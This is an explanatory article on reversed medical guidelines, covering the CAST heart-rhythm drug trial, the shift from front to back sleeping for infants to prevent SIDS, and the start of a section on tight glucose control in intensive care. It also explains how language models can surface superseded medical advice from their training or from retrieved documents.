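# Reversed medical guidelines and AI systems that have read both the old and the new advice

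## What a guideline reversal is: heart rhythm drugs after a heart attack

A clinical guideline is a medical body's recommendations on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. Medical bodies revise their guidelines as new evidence comes in, and most revisions keep the old advice or add to it. Occasionally there is a guideline reversal, in which a body withdraws or narrows its recommendation of a practice because better evidence shows the practice to be useless or harmful. Superseded advice (advice that its issuer has withdrawn or replaced) stays in textbooks, journal articles and web pages alongside the new advice, often for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from these texts and search them, so a chatbot can give a patient or doctor either version.

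One of the best-known reversals concerns two heart rhythm drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the 1980s American doctors used them to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a dummy pill.

### Why suppressing extra beats seemed sound

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and the damaged area can trigger heartbeats that come too early. Doctors call these premature ventricular beats, and many patients never feel them. Doctors began to see them when hospitals started monitoring heart rhythm continuously in the late 1960s. They treated the beats because they thought they were warning signs of the fast, chaotic rhythms that stop the heart from pumping. Suba, Fleischmann and colleagues write in *Diagnostic and prognostic significance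 of premature ventricular complexes* that hospitals did this for two decades without empirical evidence.

The fear behind the practice was reasonable. According to the registry entry for the National Institutes of Health's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly. Extra beats helped identify who was most at risk. For *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982) recorded 24 hours of heart rhythm in 430 survivors and followed them for at least a year. The quarter of patients with ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the rest. Patients whose extra beats came in pairs or runs were 3.2 times as likely to die as those without them. An earlier study, which monitored 1,739 men with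 a previous heart attack for an hour, had linked complex extra beats to three times the risk of sudden death. Bigger and colleagues thought drugs could control about 90% of the frequent or repetitive extra beats.

The reasoning was that extra beats predict death and drugs remove extra beats, so drugs should prevent deaths. Data supported the first two claims, but nobody had tested the third in a trial large enough to settle it, as Bigger and colleagues pointed out in the same paper.

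Their study was observational, meaning that it compared groups the researchers had not formed at random, such as people who took a treatment and people who did not or, in this case, people with many extra beats and people with few. Such groups differ in other ways too. Here, patients with frequent extra beats also tended to have weaker hearts. Bigger and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the beats still predicted death. But that does not show that suppressing the beats would help patients live longer.

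There were warning signs. Several trials had already tested rhythm drugs in heart attack survivors, and only beta-blockers, which slow the heart and have many other effects, had shown a significant benefit. Some of the other drugs had not even shown a trend in the right direction. According to the National Institutes of Health, these results could be explained away because most of the trials were small, they had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and they may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Doctors also knew that rhythm drugs can cause the disturbances they are meant to treat. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) surveyed 118 university cardiologists, and 98% of the 65 who answered had seen a drug make a patient's rhythm worse.

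### The trial

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups differ only by treatment and luck. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute prepared for one with a pilot study of 500 patients between 1982 and 1986. It showed that doctors could recruit such patients, adjust their doses and keep them on the pills, but it was far too small to show an effect on deaths.

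Enrolment in CAST began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Patients had to be between six days and two years past a heart attack, with at least six extra beats an hour and no symptoms or only mild ones. In a trial run, doctors first gave each patient one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and used a portable recorder to see whether the extra beats went away. By 30 March 1989, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 (75%). Only these patients went on to the next phase, where they were randomly assigned to keep taking the drug or receive a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

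This design favored the drugs because every patient in the comparison had the condition doctors wanted to treat, and the drug had already produced the effect they wanted in each of them.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim data and found 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, against 22 among 725 on placebo. The institute stopped that part of the trial. The final count, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gave it, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after ten months on average. The causes of death were these:

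| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The risk of death was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, which is a relative risk of about 2.4 and an absolute difference of 4.8 percentage points. For every 21 patients who took one of the drugs, about one died who would have lived on placebo. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.2 points for the difference, so the true figure could be as low as one extra death in 40 patients or as high as one in 14. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) gives consistent one-year survival figures of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo.

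The third drug, moricizine, looked harmless in 1989, and the investigators kept testing it. Maloney (1989), a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, warned in the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that a difference might still appear with more patients and longer follow-up. In August 1991 the investigators stopped the moricizine part of the trial too, because of excess deaths.

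### Why nobody had noticed

Practising doctors had little chance of noticing the extra deaths, even though one in 21 patients is a lot. A death rate of 8.3% over ten months was about what they expected among heart attack survivors anyway. It looked alarming only when compared with the much lower rate in the placebo group, and doctors have no such group in ordinary practice. They also had little warning from non-fatal problems, since fainting, new heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about as common in the drug group as in the placebo group.

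Doctors' experience could even have misled them. In CAST and its continuation, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress died of rhythm disturbances about 40% less often than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and most of that gap remained after adjustment for other differences. The patients who responded were healthier, or at least had less dangerous heart disease. A doctor who compared patients whose extra beats had stopped with patients whose beats persisted would have seen fewer deaths in the first group and would naturally have credited the drug.

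The extra beats served here as a surrogate outcome, which is a measurement that doctors or researchers use in place of what matters to the patient, in this case survival. Surrogates are useful because counting deaths takes thousands of patients and years, while a recorder shows within days whether extra beats have stopped. But a surrogate is a safe guide only if a treatment's effect on the measurement carries over to the outcome, and a drug can have other effects that the measurement does not detect. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats but also killed patients, and in 1991 the investigators could not say by what mechanism. Maloney wrote in his editorial that doctors should not equate a drug's efficacy with a cleaner heart recording. He noted that beta-blockers improved survival in these patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats.

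### Custom, label and guideline

CAST is the usual example of a reversal, but it mostly overturned custom. In 1982 Bigger and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on which rhythm disturbances to treat after a heart attack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for immediately life-threatening rhythms, and for less severe ones that caused symptoms, if the physician judged the benefit worth the risk. Neither use covered patients without symptoms. According to Maloney, no data supported giving the drugs to people solely because they had frequent extra beats.

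Doctors did it all the same. In a survey of American cardiologists from before the trial reported, about half of those who answered treated patients like the ones in CAST with rhythm drugs, though only 252 of 1,000 answered and beta-blockers were the commonest first choice. Maloney describes a large marketing campaign, with journal advertisements that played down the risk of new rhythm disturbances. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the news broke. (Multiplying that number by one in 21 would not give the number of deaths, because many of these people had other rhythm disorders and no heart attack behind them.)

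The written advice changed quickly once the deaths were known. Within days, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to stop using the drugs for extra beats that were not immediately life-threatening, and they changed the labels. Many doctors learned of it from the newspapers, which led some to protest. The scientific paper came out only in August. The institute defended this by saying that warning physicians first would have taken months and perhaps led to more deaths.

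The CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* recounts how guideline committees nevertheless extended the warning to the whole class of related drugs and to other kinds of structural heart disease, such as thickened heart muscle, in which nobody had run such a trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, published in 2026, likewise accepts the warning for heart attack survivors and calls the wider extension an error of interpretation. This criticism has some merit, since CAST patients were at high risk and few of them had had a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, which is now routine. But the lack of evidence of harm in other patients does not show that the drugs are safe for them, and some caution was understandable after doctors had written 200,000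 prescriptions based on a plausible theory.

Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people with otherwise healthy hearts. CAST narrowed the drug's use, so "flecainide is dangerous" is too crude as advice today. The right answer depends on the patient as well as on the year.

A reversal also differs from a replacement, in which a practice that works gives way to one that works better. For example, newer acid-suppressing drugs replaced older ones for treating stomach ulcers, but the older drugs still healed ulcers. A patient treated according to the old advice gets second-best care after a replacement, but may get something worse than no treatment after a reversal.

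### Grades of evidence

Guideline committees today attach grades to their recommendations, partly so that readers can tell well-tested advice from custom. The European Society of Cardiology grades each recommendation twice, on a scheme that the *Brazilian guidelines on chronic venous disease* also use. The class expresses how firmly the committee recommends something. Class I means that a treatment is beneficial, class II that evidence or opinion is divided (IIa leaning in favour, IIb less certain), and class III that the treatment does not help and may harm. The level expresses what kind of evidence stands behind the class:

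- **Level A:** several randomised trials, or meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.
- **Level B:** a single randomised trial, or large studies without randomisation.
- **Level C:** expert consensus, small studies, retrospective studies and registries.

A recommendation can be in class I without strong evidence, because the definition of class I requires evidence "and/or general agreement". In 1986, a committee that believed in suppressing extra beats could have put it in class I with level C evidence under these rules. After CAST, the same committee would have had to move it to class III, level B.

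Such combinations are common. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examines 76 European and American heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of their nearly 11,000 recommendations, 48.9% were class I, but only 14.1% had level A evidence and 46.0% rested on level C. The share with level A evidence did not rise over the twelve years.

The level of evidence behind a recommendation is a fair predictor of whether it will last. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared all 619 class I recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, with each guideline's next version. The guideline committees had kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%), and omitted 67 (10.8%). They kept 90.5% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or observational data, and 73.7%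 of those based on expert opinion alone.

The 67 omissions outnumber the downgrades and reversals together. The committee may have omitted a recommendation because it was wrong, obsolete, or too obvious to print. Whatever the reason, the new guideline includes no notice that the old advice has lapsed.

Other researchers have measured how fast advice goes out of date, which includes changes short of reversal. In Spain's national guideline programme, 92.0% of a sample of 113 recommendations were still valid after one year, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. A recommendation counted as out of date once a new study appeared that could prompt an update, though the reviewers agreed poorly on which studies qualified. New evidence changed the direction of only one recommendation, on drug treatment for depression. Whole guidelines go out of date at a comparable pace. About 86% of those from England's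 National Institute for Health and Care Excellence were up to date three years after publication, and half needed an update after five. Most of these changes refine or add to existing advice, and only a small share reverse it.

### How common reversals are

The most-cited count of medical reversals comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They searched the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of new treatments and 1,229 in which an established practice did well or the result was unclear. In the remaining 415 trials, an established practice failed to beat an older or simpler alternative.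 They checked these against systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, then dropped 19 and kept 396.

One of the 396 reversals concerns the long compression stockings that national stroke guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of some 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings developed a clot, against 10.5% of those without, while 5% of the stocking group and 1% of the others had adverse events. This is a guideline reversal in the full sense, but other entries fit the term less well. Wearable activity trackers are listed because dieters who used them lost 3.5 kg over two years, while dieters without them lost 5.9 kg, but people buy trackers for themselves, so they are hardly a medical recommendation. The sleeping pill zopiclone is listed because it did no better than placebo on most measures in a trial with 16 people on the pill and 12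 on placebo. A trial that small could detect only a very large benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%); for the rest, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. The list is best read as a catalogue of practices that failed a serious test, with some weak entries.

Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied nearly the same method to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials. The practices had been in use for a median of 9 years before the trials that contradicted them, and the longest had been in use for 50. Both figures are minimums because they count from the first published trace of each practice.

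A stricter way to count reversals is to compare successive guidelines directly. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 129 guidelines on gut and liver diseases that had appeared in at least two versions between 1990 and 2019. They counted a reversal only if the newer version recommended against something the older one had recommended and put nothing in its place. They found 11, in 10 guidelines. Two of these concern the same drug, pentoxifylline, for severe liver inflammation from alcohol. An American guideline had suggested it in 2010 because one randomised trial had found fewer deaths among treated patients. By 2018 there were nine trials and two meta-analyses, and the advice had been dropped. A single randomised trial therefore doesn't guarantee that a recommendation will last either. Even with this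 strict definition, it is hard to separate reversals from replacements. Another of the 11 is a Japanese recommendation to switch patients from one blood thinner to another before certain procedures, but the newer version offers the alternative of continuing the first drug or using a newer one.

The table sets the counts side by side. The percentages for established practices are divisions of the studies' own numbers.

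| Study | Denominator | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 randomised trials | 396 | 13% |
| The same, established practices only | 1,644 randomised trials | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 randomised cancer trials | 64 | 4% |
| The same, established practices only | 495 randomised cancer trials | 64 | 13% |
| Gholami and colleagues | 129 guidelines with two or more versions | 11, in 10 guidelines | 8% of guidelines |
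| Neuman and colleagues | 619 class I heart recommendations | 57, including downgrades | 9% |

These percentages describe only what researchers chose to test, so they are not the share of all medical practice that is wrong, although people sometimes quote them that way. Trials take a lot of money and effort, so researchers run them where they have doubts, and nobody runs a randomised trial of setting broken legs. Suppose hospitals use 1,000 practices, and researchers doubt 100 of them, test those, and find that 25 fail. The failure rate in trials is 25%, but the known failures are 2.5% of all practices, and the true rate among the 900 untested ones could be almost anything. An earlier count, limited to articles on established practices, found 146 reversals out of 363, or 40%, and the same caution applies to it.

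Publication also affects the share of reversals. Leading journals favor surprising results, which raises the share, while many negative trials are never published, which lowers it. Each trial also counts once, whether the practice reaches 200,000 people or a few hundred. Haslam and colleagues interpret their 4% as a sign that most cancer practices in use are supported by evidence. That seems too generous, because two thirds of the trials in their denominator tested new treatments, which could not have been reversals whatever the result, and practices that nobody tested are not counted.

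The counts do show that reversals happen regularly in every branch of medicine, and that a practice has typically been around for years, during which people write about it, before it is reversed.

### How a language model comes by a medical answer

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. When someone asks about extra heartbeats after a heart attack, the model can answer from its weights alone, without looking anything up. Training on a 1982 paper in favour of treatment and a 1989 report against it adjusted the same weights, which do not store the two as separate, dated documents.

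A model's training cutoff is the date after which it has seen little or no text in training. If a medical body reverses its advice after that date, the model's weights cannot reflect the change. A reversal from shortly before the cutoff may also be poorly reflected, because the training text may include decades of writing about the old advice and only a few months of writing about the new. CAST should be an easy case, because doctors have been writing about it for more than 35 years, mostly as a warning.

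The other route is retrieval, in which a search system finds documents on the web or in a hospital's own library when the user asks a question, and passes them to the model to base its answer on. This gets around the cutoff because the documents can be from yesterday, but they can also be from 1985. Search systems rank documents mainly by how closely they match the question, and an old paper that recommends a drug for a condition matches a question about them just as well as the paper that ended the drug's use.

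## Putting babies to sleep on their front

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many childcare books and clinics told parents to put babies to sleep on their front. This position greatly raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the sudden death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after a full investigation. Nobody had decisive evidence against the heart rhythm drugs before CAST, but researchers had gathered data against front sleeping some twenty years before doctors withdrew the advice. Nobody had pooled the results.

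### Where the advice came from

In the early twentieth century doctors blamed such deaths on mothers, often drunk, who rolled onto their babies in bed. By the 1940s autopsies had made this explanation seem unlikely in most cases, and pathologists looked for other ways a baby might suffocate. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, reported that about two thirds of the babies thought to have suffocated lay face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way at the time. A health campaign then told parents not to put babies to sleep on their front.

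*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) describes how the campaign soon ended. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and measured the oxygen in the air they breathed. The oxygen level fell only under a rubber sheet, and the babies moved when something obstructed their breathing. Woolley also objected that talk of suffocation made grieving parents feel guilty. His experiment was reasonable evidence that blankets do not smother a typical baby. But SIDS kills only a few babies in a thousand, and those few may be unusually vulnerable, so testing a handful of healthy babies could not show that sleeping face down was safe.

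The case for putting babies to sleep on their front came partly from military medicine. According to Högberg and Bergström (1997), in *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd* ("Doctors' advice increased the risk of sudden infant death"), medics in the Second World War and the Korean War laid unconscious soldiers half on their front so that they would not choke on vomit. Babies vomit often, so American doctors began to recommend a similar position for them. Researchers in the 1960s, who mostly studied premature babies, reported other benefits, such as less reflux and colic. Speakers presented these at a paediatric congress in Vienna in 1971, which helped the advice spread in Europe. Högberg and Bergström trace the error to doctors applying a rule for treating sick people to healthy babies.

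Babies do benefit in some ways from sleeping on their front. They develop motor skills sooner, have rounder heads and sleep longer, but the longer sleep is probably part of the danger. *Evidence Base for 2022 Updated Recommendations for a Safe Infant Sleeping Environment* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022) explains that babies rouse less easily on their front, and rousing protects them when something goes wrong during sleep. They can also overheat or breathe in the air they have just breathed out.

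A baby's anatomy makes choking on vomit more likely when it lies on its front than on its back, the opposite of what people had feared. When a baby lies on its back, the windpipe is above the gullet, so vomit would have to move upwards to enter it. When the baby lies on its front, vomit collects at the opening of the windpipe.

### Forty-five years of books

Gilbert and colleagues searched two London medical libraries for books and pamphlets on infant care from 1940 to 2002 and found 83 that mentioned sleeping position. One reviewer classified each recommendation without seeing the publication date. Until the mid-1950s, all but one of the recommendations, from 1943, favoured the back or side. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share favoured the front.

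The best-known convert was the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock. His *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in the 1955 edition and the front in 1956. The 1958 edition gave the reason that a baby on its back who vomits is "more likely to choke on the vomitus". Spock added that such a baby tends to keep its head turned to one side, which may flatten the skull. Many other authors repeated both arguments, and some had their own:

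- **Shepard, *Care of the Well Baby* (1960):** front sleeping reduces wind and makes breathing easier, and only a very weak baby could suffocate.
- **Illingworth, *The Normal Child* (1968):** it reduces wind.
- **Bax and Bernal, *Your Child's First Five Years* (1974):** it reduces coughing caused by mucus.

Not every book recommended front sleeping. Zabriskie's *Mother and Baby in Pictures* (1953) warned that a baby on its abdomen could suffocate and told parents never to allow it. *A Baby in the House* (1966), by Gordon and Gordon, called front sleeping "an American fashion to strengthen the back" and said the danger was too great to justify it. Three editions of Nelson's paediatrics textbook, from 1945 to 1959, said that position hardly mattered. So the advice parents got depended a good deal on which book they owned. The books stopped recommending the front after 1988, but they did not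 consistently recommend the back until 1995. Language models may learn from the older editions as well as the newer ones.

As with the heart rhythm drugs, much of this was custom, with little formal guidance behind it. Högberg and Bergström found no article on the benefits of front sleeping in Sweden's main medical journal from 1964 to 1978, and no circular on it from the national health board. They think doctors passed the idea to clinic nurses at meetings. Older people sometimes recognized the danger. In 1965 Bergström left his firstborn son asleep on his stomach in a pram outside a shop in Umeå, and an elderly woman rushed in to raise the alarm.

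### How to add up studies

Nobody has run a randomised trial of sleeping position and SIDS. Such a trial would need a huge number of babies and would now be unethical. The evidence comes mainly from case-control studies, in which researchers compare the sleeping positions of babies who died of SIDS (the cases) with those of living babies from the same community (the controls).

The usual measure of association is the odds ratio. In a Melbourne study by Cameron and Williams (1986), 69% of 208 babies who died had usually slept on their front, against 41% of 393 living babies. The odds of front sleeping were 69/31, or 2.2, among the babies who died and 41/59, or 0.69, among the living babies. The odds ratio is 2.2/0.69, or 3.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Because SIDS is rare, an odds ratio of 3 means roughly three times the risk.

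One small study rarely settles anything, so researchers pool several in a meta-analysis. The standard method works on the natural logarithm of each odds ratio and gives more weight to more precise studies:

pooled ln(OR) = Σ(wᵢ × ln ORᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / varianceᵢ

For a simple case-control study, the variance is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where the letters are the numbers of cases and controls in each sleeping position. Larger numbers give a smaller variance and so a larger weight. The standard error of the pooled result is 1/√Σwᵢ. The 95% confidence interval is the pooled result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back from logarithms.

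A cumulative meta-analysis repeats this calculation each time a study comes out:

1. Sort the studies by date of publication.
2. Calculate the odds ratio and interval for the first study.
3. Add the second study and pool the two, then add the third and pool all three, and so on.
4. Note the year in which the interval first excludes 1.

Here is an invented example with three studies:

| Invented study | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Weight | Pooled so far (95% interval) |
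|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 2.0 (0.75 to 5.33) | 4 | 2.00 (0.75 to 5.33) |
| B, year 4 | 1.8 (0.75 to 4.32) | 5 | 1.89 (0.98 to 3.63) |
| C, year 7 | 2.0 (0.95 to 4.20) | 7 | 1.94 (1.19 to 3.16) |

After study C the weights add up to 16, so the standard error is 1/√16, or 0.25. The pooled logarithm is (4 × 0.693 + 5 × 0.588 + 7 × 0.693) / 16, or 0.660. Its interval runs from 0.170 to 1.150, which is 1.19 to 3.16 when converted back from logarithms. A reader who took the three studies one at a time could dismiss each as inconclusive, because none excludes "no effect" by itself, but the pooled result excludes it from year 7 onward.

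### What the real studies showed, and when

Gilbert and colleagues found 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who died of SIDS with those of living babies, and 24 of these studies recorded back and side sleeping separately. Their cumulative analysis showed that sleeping on the front, compared with the back, was linked to a statistically significant increase in the risk of SIDS by 1970, after only two studies, one from London and one from Northern Ireland. The pooled odds ratio was 2.93, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47.

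They used a random-effects model, which adds a term to each study's variance to allow for real differences between studies. They estimated this term from all the studies, including those from decades later, and used it at every step. This was cautious because it widens the interval.

In another respect, 1970 is too early, because a reviewer that year could not have done the sum from published papers. Carpenter, who led the London study, published his figures on position only in 1972, as a bar chart, and gave the exact numbers to Gilbert and colleagues much later. A reviewer in 1972 would have had to read values off the chart. The basic finding was older, though. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), a British charity's summary of the research, cites a 1965 study in which babies who died were less likely to have slept on their back.

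A confidence interval that starts at 1.15 is also weak evidence in these studies. Researchers were looking at many possible causes of SIDS, and when enough are tested, some will look harmful by chance. Repeating the analysis after every new study makes such chance findings more likely. A careful committee in 1972 might well have asked for more data before advising parents. But there was no evidence that the existing advice had any benefit to weigh against a possible tripling of deaths, and researchers could have collected more data quickly if anyone had asked.

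No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986. Several groups collected data in those years but did not publish them at the time. A British study from 1976–1979 came out in 1988, and an American one from 1978–1979 in 1992. Froggatt, who led the Northern Irish study, doubted his result because it held for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which they died. In 1972 Bergman reported that 85% of SIDS babies in a large American study lay on their front, and claimed, without control data, that other babies slept the same way. Some researchers compared the front with all other positions together, which hid part of the risk because sleeping on the side is also somewhat dangerous. That comparison did not exclude "no effect" until 1986, when five studies together gave an odds ratio of 3.00 (1.69 to 5.31). The first overview of the studies appeared in 1988.

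The advice also made its own harm harder to see. Families who follow health advice tend to be better off, and their babies are at lower risk of SIDS in any sleeping position. While experts recommended front sleeping, these families were more likely to use it, which made it look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. In studies published up to 1995, mostly from before the advice changed, the pooled odds ratio for SIDS with front rather than back sleeping was 2.95 (1.69 to 5.15). In later studies it was 6.91 (4.63 to 10.32). Reluctance among bereaved parents to report a position they have learned is dangerous may also explain some of the increase. If the true risk had been smaller, the healthy adopter effect could have hidden it completely.

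### The cost of the delay

Gilbert and colleagues estimate that harmful advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They assumed that, with the right advice, the SIDS rate in every earlier year would have matched the rate in the year after the government's campaign, which was 0.6 deaths after the first month of life per 1,000 live births. They counted deaths above that rate as excess. They also estimate at least 50,000 deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia combined, but do not show the calculation.

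They rightly call the first estimate crude, because it attributes the whole difference in rates to sleeping advice. Using it to measure the lives a timely review would have saved also assumes that experts would have accepted the result by 1974 and that parents would have switched at once. Neither is likely, given how long books took to recommend putting babies on their backs even after the campaigns. A five-year delay would reduce the total substantially, but it would still be thousands of deaths in one country.

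### The campaigns

The Dutch were the first to move away from front sleeping, which they had taken up after the Vienna congress. By 1986 their cot death rate had tripled, according to *The Politics of Cot Death*, an article from the British maternity charity AIMS. In 1987 a paediatrician's lecture on the danger got wide publicity. The share of Dutch babies sleeping on their front fell from about half to 19% within a year, and SIDS deaths fell by 40%.

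Case-control studies from England in 1990 and New Zealand in 1991 found that front sleepers had 8.8 and 5.7 times the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) of other babies. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Australia launched national campaigns in 1991, and their SIDS rates halved within a couple of years. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised against front sleeping in 1992, and the national "Back to Sleep" campaign followed in 1994. The American SIDS rate fell from 120 per 100,000 live births in 1992 to 56 in 2001. SIDS rates fell by 50 to 70% in many countries.

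### Fewer deaths or different labels?

Doctors diagnose SIDS when they can find no other cause of death, so its rate depends partly on how they fill in death certificates. The British rate rose in the 1970s, and research in the 1990s confirmed that SIDS had really increased. When the rate rose, some experts thought doctors were merely relabelling deaths they had once put down to lung disease, since SIDS had become an official cause of death only in 1971. But SIDS and respiratory deaths combined stayed level while other infant deaths declined.

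The same doubt applies to the fall in SIDS deaths. Some American coroners now write "suffocation" or "unknown cause" instead of "SIDS". Counting all sudden unexpected infant deaths, whatever the label, avoids this problem. *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (Riehle-Colarusso, 2026) gives the combined rates for the 1990s, and Moon and colleagues give the other figures in this table. All figures are deaths per 100,000 live births.

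| Period | SIDS alone | All sudden unexpected infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 120 to 56 (1992–2001), down 53% | 154.6 to 93.9 (1990–1999), down 39% |
| 2009–2019 | 54 to 33, down 39% | 99 to 90.1, down 9% |

In the 1990s the SIDS rate and the total rate both fell by a little over 60 deaths per 100,000. The periods do not match exactly, but relabelling cannot explain much of the fall in SIDS, because the total fell too. Relabelling explains more than half of the fall in SIDS after 2009, when SIDS fell by 21 per 100,000 and the total by only 9. The often-quoted 75% fall in American SIDS since the early 1990s therefore overstates the progress. Differences in labelling also make comparisons between countries unreliable. *Social and environmental risk factors for unintentional suffocation among infants in China* cites research in which officials attributed 43% of unexpected infant deaths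 to suffocation in bed in New Zealand, but only 4% in England and Wales.

The remaining question is whether sleeping position caused the real part of the fall. The *Clinical Evidence Handbook* notes that rates in some countries had begun to drop before the national campaigns. Parents there may have already heard the news, as AIMS reports many British families had. Högberg and Bergström cite an analysis in which sleeping position was the only outside factor that had changed, while mothers smoked as much as before.

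The size of the fall in SIDS deaths is also consistent with the change in sleeping position. In the Norwegian county of Hordaland, a campaign that began in January 1990 cut front sleeping from 64% to 8% of babies. If front sleeping triples the risk, the death rate should have fallen by 49%, and it halved. The same calculation for the Netherlands gives a fall of about a third, slightly less than the actual 40%. Sleeping position probably accounts for most of the decline around the time of the campaigns, though not for every later change in the SIDS rate.

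### The advice now

The academy's current policy is in Moon, Carlin and Hand (2022), *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths*. Every caregiver should place a baby on its back for every sleep until its first birthday, including babies with reflux. Sleeping on the side is not safe, partly because babies easily roll from their side onto their front. A baby who can roll both ways may stay in the position it chooses. The surface should be firm and flat, with no pillows, blankets or soft toys. The baby should sleep in the parents' room, ideally for at least the first six months, but not in their bed. Babies still benefit from time on their front while they are awake and someone is watching.

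The academy grades its recommendation of back sleeping A, its highest grade, even though there are no randomised trials. That grade requires consistent, good-quality evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, which here comes from case-control studies. The policy expires after five years, in mid-2027, unless the academy renews, revises or retires it.

About 3,400 American babies still die suddenly and unexpectedly each year, and the rate rose from 92.9 to 100.9 per 100,000 between 2020 and 2022. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a fifth of American mothers place their babies on the side or front within six months of birth. Some parents worry about choking, and others find that their baby sleeps badly on its back. Finland revised its guidelines on sleeping position in 2000, but its maternity clinics often kept recommending the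 side for several years, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*.

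## Tight blood sugar control in intensive care

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar even if they have never had diabetes, and those with very high levels are more likely to die. In the 2000s many intensive care units used insulin to bring blood sugar down to the normal range, which doctors call tight glucose control. Unlike the heart rhythm drugs and front sleeping, tight control came into use with support from a randomised trial of whether it saved lives. Eight years later, a trial four times as large showed that it increased deaths.

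### The Leuven trial

In severe illness, the liver keeps making glucose even though the body releases plenty of insulin. Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, in *Outcome benefit of intensive insulin therapy in the critically ill*, think this is probably central to high blood sugar in these patients. Observational studies had linked high blood sugar to infections, organ failure and death, but Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1* notes that controlled trials in intensive care were lacking. As with extra heartbeats, high blood sugar might only have been a sign of how sick patients were, rather than a cause of harm.

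In *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (2001), Greet Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, randomly assigned 1,548 patients in a single surgical unit to one of two blood sugar targets. One group got enough insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), roughly the normal fasting range. The other group's target was 180 to 200 mg/dL. The patients were on ventilators after surgery, mostly heart surgery, and the unit gave them glucose through a vein early in their stay.

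Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, which is one life saved for every 29 patients. Deaths in hospital fell by 34%, bloodstream infections by 46%, and kidney failure that required dialysis or similar treatment by 41%. The survival benefit came from patients who stayed in the unit for more than five days. The team checked the results at planned intervals and stopped the trial early because the benefit looked clear.

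### How one hospital's result became general advice

The reaction was enthusiastic. A 2003 review on Medicine Matters called tight control the first treatment since mechanical ventilation to reduce intensive care deaths so much. In her review *How does blood glucose control with insulin save lives in intensive care?*, Van den Berghe took the benefit as given and looked for the mechanism. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations pushed for early adoption in medical as well as surgical units, although the trial had included only surgical patients.

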